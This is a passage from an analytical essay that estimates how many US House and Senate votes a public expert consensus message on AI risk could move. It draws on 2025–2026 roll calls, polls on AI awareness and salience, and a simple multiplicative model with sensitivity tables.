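| Senate, November 19, 2026: permitting bill | 15–31 | 47–2 | 62–33 |
| House, December 1, 2026: permitting bill | 46–165 | 202–11 | 249–176 |

The Senate rows count independents as Democrats. In the House, one independent also voted yes.

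The 99–1 vote shows that almost no senator wanted to be seen defending the moratorium, but it reveals little about how many had liked the idea. It also shows that a policy an industry wants can lose badly. Leading the Future launched the following month to seek a national rule that overrides state laws, which is close to what the Senate had just rejected.

The permitting vote is harder to interpret because the bill combined several issues. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) quotes an environmental lawyer who objected that the bill would lead to more gas power plants for data centers. Oregon's two Democratic senators tried to add a ban on data centers on public lands, but Republican leaders didn't allow a vote on it. House Democratic leaders opposed the bill because of its effects on environmental law, tribal sovereignty and court review, according to CBS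 News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

A member could therefore have voted yes to make data centers pay for their power, or no to stop the government from approving them faster. A researcher comparing these votes with district opinion on data centers wouldn't know which vote to count as agreeing with the voters.

The data center provision probably owes something to public anger. MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that four senators, two from each party, negotiated the final deal in the weeks before the election, when Democrats were campaigning against data centers across the country. Voters couldn't have influenced the provision by replacing members, because those elected in November don't take their seats until January. They could have influenced it only if sitting members anticipated their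 reaction. Any such influence came while senators were writing the bill, so it doesn't appear in any roll call.

A lame-duck session, which falls between an election and the start of the next Congress, can also help test for anticipation, meaning that members vote with voters' later reactions in mind. Members who lost or are retiring no longer need to please voters, so researchers can compare their votes with those of returning colleagues. This bill is poorly suited to that test because there is very little difference between departing and returning members to explain. Republicans lost the most seats, and only 11 of the 213 House Republicans who voted opposed the bill.

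### No floor vote on catastrophic risk

The House left for the election without voting on any of the eleven AI bills its committees had approved over the summer. When Congress returned, the permitting bill was its first major action, according to the Associated Press. The day after the election, Hashim wrote about a law on the most advanced AI systems as a possibility for 2027.

Probably neither chamber of Congress had held a floor vote by December 3, 2026, on a bill aimed mainly at catastrophic risk from advanced AI. This is less certain for the Senate than for the House, because a senator can sometimes force a vote on an amendment to an unrelated bill.

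Members of Congress had written bills on AI, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced systems from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, received $200,000 in support from Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin take this as a sign of how far the group had strayed from its mission, but it may have been supporting a likely winner.

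Hashim predicts that in the first months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, one that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would have to sign the bill. If this happens, the votes will have changed because new members replaced old ones, but mostly over other issues, since the polls suggest that few people elected these members in order to regulate AI.

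### Why electricity costs got further

People can see their electricity bills and find out whether a company wants to build a data center nearby. Their local government can often stop the project, and they can also vote on it directly, without waiting for a legislator to learn what they think. The danger from a future AI system is much less visible, and a town can do almost nothing about it.

The electricity issue also fit into a permitting bill that powerful groups already wanted. Clean energy companies, the oil and gas industry, the AFL-CIO and other unions supported it, while several major environmental groups and the NAACP opposed it. Senators had been working on permit rules for years, so adding a provision on data center costs was much easier than building support for a new law.

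Party was a far better guide to votes on the bill than the positions of energy companies. About 95% of House Republicans who voted supported it, compared with 22% of House Democrats. Geman (2026), in *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*, points out that most Democrats opposed it even though renewable energy groups supported it. Party leaders may also have influenced the vote, since a third of Senate Democrats voted yes along with their leader, Chuck Schumer, while House Democratic leaders voted no.

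Industry support probably did more to get the bill to the floor. Republican leaders made it a priority for the weeks before Democrats took over, while several Democrats wanted to wait for the next Congress, when they would have more power. A bill that only made data centers pay more, without benefiting energy companies, might not have received a vote in December.

The two votes on AI were not consistently for or against industry. In 2025, the Senate rejected a measure that parts of the AI industry wanted, and in 2026 both chambers passed a measure that energy companies wanted. In both cases, members could tell voters that they had stood up to AI companies, which may explain both results.

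Expert agreement contributed very little to the fight over electricity costs. Supporters of the permitting law cited an estimate by the White House Council of Economic Advisers that it would cut the average household's electricity bill by $178 to $251 a year. But those economists work for the president who was promoting the law, and their estimate isn't a consensus. Opposition to data centers grew out of local disputes about prices, water and land, and didn't depend on what share of specialists agreed.

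Experts were a little more visible on catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues describe a Montana campaign ad that showed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. But most Democratic ads about AI seem to have focused on data centers, tax breaks and tech companies. This is consistent with the experiments in which messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction, since campaigns choose their messages by testing them.

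People who work in AI probably had more effect through donations and pressure inside their companies, neither of which required the public to learn what experts think. Hashim and Irwin report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the donors who mobilized against Leading the Future, and that the backlash from OpenAI's staff cost the group $25 million. Both could still affect votes in Congress if members now expect the industry to punish them less for supporting regulation.

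Members of Congress also differ less by party on AI in general than on data centers. Newsweek scored every member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, while the parties' scores on AI overall were mixed. Measures on catastrophic risk may therefore still draw votes from both parties, which is increasingly unlikely for measures on electricity costs. A Republican who has defended data centers for two years could support testing of advanced AI without reversing that position.

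## An estimate of how many votes an AI consensus could move

Multiplying the links together suggests that a consensus message about AI would move one or two votes in the House and fewer than one in the Senate. Generous assumptions raise this to about 17 and 4. These figures are only illustrations, because most of the inputs are assumptions. The calculation is:

Votes moved = Members × Reach × Gain × Share lasting × Slope

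*Reach* is the share of adults who hear the message, and *gain* is the number of percentage points the message adds to support among them. *Share lasting* is the fraction of the gain that remains when Congress votes. The slope measures responsiveness, as before.

| Assumed input or result | Central case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 30% | 80% |
| Gain among people reached | 2 points | 4 points |
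| Share lasting | 50% | 80% |
| Rise in national support | 0.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Slope | 1 | 1.5 |
| House votes moved | 1.3 | 16.7 |
| Senate votes moved | 0.3 | 3.8 |

These are averages. In the central case, if members decided independently, there would be about a 27% chance that no House vote changed.

### How many people have heard the warnings

Pollsters don't seem to have asked Americans directly whether they have heard that experts are warning about AI. The nearest measure is in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risk. The group asked 300 Americans to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counted those who named AI, robots or computers. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and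 34% later in 2026.

The group calls the method rough. It misses people who have heard the warnings but think that nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more likely. It may also overcount, because the participants came from an online panel and may see more news about AI than most people do. The signed statement on extinction risk came out between the second and third surveys, and the share rose by only three points, which could easily be chance.

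Other polls give a sense of how far ideas about AI spread:

| What people had heard | Share of US adults | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90% | Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) |
| Google Gemini | 83% | Verasight |
| Claude | 51% | Verasight |
| That AI can "hallucinate", or make things up | 47% | Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* |

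A reach of 30% therefore looks reasonable. A reach of 80% would make a message from AI researchers about as well known as Gemini, which Google can promote to everyone who uses its search engine or phones. People would also have to believe the message. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, university researchers were the most trusted source of guidance on AI safety, but one in five adults trusted nobody.

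The estimate should also leave out people who have already heard the warnings, because the polls already reflect any effect on them. It can include only the people a new campaign would reach for the first time.

### Measured values for the other inputs

The assumed gain of two points is close to what the climate experiments found, if answers about AI policy vary as widely as answers about climate policy. The climate message raised support by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, and answers had a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the effect was about 0.05 standard deviations. Eom and colleagues asked about federal funding for AI research on a seven-point scale, and the standard deviation was about 29 points when converted to a 100-point scale. It was about 31 for the question about local data centers in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither question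 is about regulating AI companies, but the spread is similar enough that an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is still a fair guess.

The number of people this moves depends on how many already agree. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, found that after reading arguments for both sides, 65% of likely voters supported a formal safety review of advanced AI models and 19% opposed it. An effect of 0.05 would raise that 65% by about 1.8 percentage points.

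The estimate assumes that 50% of the gain lasts, and the only measured value near that comes from one week after a climate message. The slope of 1.08 comes from Matsusaka's study of state legislators. With these values and a reach of 34%, the estimate is 1.4 House votes and 0.3 Senate votes, almost the same as the central case. If the gain halved every week for four weeks, the House figure would fall to 0.2.

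Polls of the usual size would not detect a shift this small, since detecting a rise of 0.3 points would take two surveys of roughly 400,000 people each. Ordinary events move opinion much more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between its winter and summer surveys in 2026, an increase about 40 times the central gain. Over the same months, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, which is eight times the central gain but still not statistically significant.

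### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The low gain is the one the 27-country climate experiment would imply for an evenly split public. The other low values are guesses.

| Input | Low value | High value | House votes at the low value | House votes at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 10% | 80% | 0.4 | 3.5 |
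| Gain | 0.8 points | 4 points | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Share lasting | 10% | 80% | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Slope | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| All four together | | | 0.01 | 16.7 |

Increasing reach could raise the estimate the most, and reach is also the easiest input to buy. But showing the message to every adult in the country would still move only 4.4 House votes. The optimistic total of 17 votes requires all four inputs to be high at once, and no climate experiment has found a total effect close to four points that mostly lasts.

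The low estimate depends most on the share of the opinion change that lasts and on the slope between district opinion and votes. These two quantities are also the least well measured, because few experiments followed people beyond one survey and the best estimates of the slope come from comparing different districts. Better evidence on either would improve the estimate more than another experiment on the wording of the message.

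### Compared with close votes

| Vote | Result | Switched votes needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-energy cuts, Senate, 2025 | 51–50 | 1 |
| Clean-energy cuts, House, 2025 | 218–214 | 2 |
| Waxman-Markey climate bill, House, 2009 | 219–212 | 4 |
| Permitting bill, Senate, 2026 | 62–33 | 15 |
| Permitting bill, House, 2026 | 249–176 | 37 |
| Removing the moratorium on state AI laws, Senate, 2025 | 99–1 | 49 |

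The central estimate is smaller than all of these margins, though it comes close on the clean-energy cuts. The optimistic estimate would have been enough to reverse the three climate votes, but not either vote on the permitting bill or the vote on the moratorium. Members were also least likely to switch sides on the closest votes, because nearly all of them voted with their party.

A small expected shift in votes can still matter when no one yet knows how close the vote will be. Suppose that a year before the vote, a House bill is as likely to pass as to fail, and forecasts of its yes votes are typically off by about 20. An extra 1.3 votes would then raise its chance of passing from 50% to about 53%, and 17 extra votes would raise it to about 80%. For comparison, Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill lowered its chances by 13 percentage points.

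In the Senate, 56 Democrats would still need four of the 44 Republicans to overcome a filibuster. An AI consensus would move an average of 1.7 Republicans in the optimistic case and 0.1 in the central case.

### If more voters cared

Even if public support stayed the same, a consensus message could move votes by making more people care about AI, so that legislators gave existing majorities more weight.

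There is room for AI to become a priority for more voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction was likely and did not list AI.

The earlier formula for salience can turn this into votes:

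Rise in the chance of a yes vote = d × Rise in salience × (Support − 50)

Here salience is the share of voters who put AI in their top two issues, and *d* is still 0.8, an invented value. The table shows the formula's results for the 65% who supported safety reviews in AIPI's poll and the 86% who supported independent safety standards in the September Quinnipiac University Poll.

| Share of voters with AI in their top two issues | House votes at 65% support | House votes at 86% support |
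|---|---|---|
| Rises from 6% to 8.5% | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Rises from 6% to 12% | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Rises from 6% to 31% | 13 | 31 |

The first row gives the effect if one in ten of the voters who worry about AI but don't treat it as a top issue began to do so, and the last row gives the effect if all of them did. Even the first row is at least as large as the central case. But nobody has measured *d* for AI, and if it were 0.2 instead, every figure would be a quarter as large. The formula also assumes that the people who start to care are divided in the same way as the public. If a bill's opponents became more engaged than its supporters, the same rise in salience could reduce the bill's votes.

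There is very little evidence that learning of a consensus makes people care more in this sense. The closest result from the climate experiments is a rise in worry of 1.7 points out of 100, and people who worry about an issue don't necessarily vote on it. Awareness of AI as an extinction risk grew almost fivefold between the end of 2022 and 2026 in the Existential Risk Observatory surveys, yet AI remained a low priority. Support without much concern dates back to at least April 2023, when Rethink Priorities, a research organization, estimated that 70% of adults wanted AI regulated the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, while 72% worried little or not at all about its effects on their lives.

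Questions that mention only AI make it look more salient than it is. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten voters told Fox News in May 2026 that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but they didn't have to weigh it against the cost of living. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, asked whether voters would be more or less likely to support a member of Congress who backed a ban on state AI laws. That is closer to the right question, but respondents learned about the vote from the poll, and most voters would never hear of it.

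Events may do more than messages to raise salience. Jain points to abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until afterward. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would raise the salience of AI. If so, a consensus message might matter mainly by giving people an explanation, and legislators a ready proposal, when the crisis came.

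### What the formula leaves out

The slope of 1 is probably too high for sitting members. If the true slope were 0.5, the central estimate would be about 0.7 House votes.

News coverage could raise the estimate. A campaign might reach 10% of adults directly and the rest through reporters, who would also repeat the message so that its effect fades more slowly. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that heavy media attention to rogue AI agents in the summer of 2026 helped raise awareness. But reporters cover disputes, so people who hear about a consensus this way will usually also hear from someone who rejects it.

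Opponents wouldn't need to reach as many people. If a counter-message lowered support by 3.3 points, as the false climate petition did, and half of that loss lasted, reaching 18% of adults would cancel the whole central gain. Some of the public is already receptive to such a message. In September 2026, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt (Landymore 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

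A party leader could lower public concern about AI by much more than an expert consensus would raise it. If the 14-point fall among Republicans between May and September was real, and Republicans are about a third of the public, it lowered the national share who thought AI was moving too fast by nearly five points, about 16 times the gain in the central estimate.

### Bills that never reach the floor

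All of these estimates apply only if the bill gets a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what comes to the floor, and members can bypass them only with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures and rarely succeeds. The Senate majority leader has similar control over most bills. If an AI bill has a one-in-ten chance of a floor vote, the central estimate falls from 1.3 votes to 0.13.

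Leaders also choose the text, and support for AI policy depends heavily on what is proposed. AIPI asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, and 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Polls on slowing AI down vary nearly as much. In August, 72% supported pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, according to Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). At the end of September, only 30% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% preferred slowing down. A leader who replaced one proposal with another could therefore change support by far more than any consensus message has.

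Close results also partly reflect the decisions of leaders, who count votes in advance and, once they have enough, often let members from difficult districts vote no. If public opinion brought them two extra votes, they might let two other members vote no, and the result would be just as close.

The formula could also understate the effect, because congressional leaders pay attention to public opinion too. If a rise in support or salience persuaded them to schedule a vote on a bill that would otherwise have died in committee, that could matter more than changing a few floor votes. The data center provision in the permitting law may be an example.

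### Seats change hands all at once

The formula adds the same 0.3 points to every member's chance of voting yes. Elections replace individual members, and each replacement can change a vote completely. Matsusaka estimated that replacing an opponent with a supporter raises the chance of a yes vote by 51 points. At that rate, fewer than three replacements would produce the central estimate of 1.3 votes, and about 33 would produce the optimistic estimate.

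A consensus message could help replace members of Congress if it led a few people to choose candidates based on AI. In the earlier example, 0.5% of voters choosing on AI alone added 0.3 points to the Democratic margin. If each point of margin decides about four House seats, this would flip about one seat on average, which would shift the count on an AI bill by about half a vote. The actual number of seats could be none, or three if several races were extremely close. If one of those seats decided the majority, it would also decide which party controls the floor, and the effect on AI legislation could be far larger.
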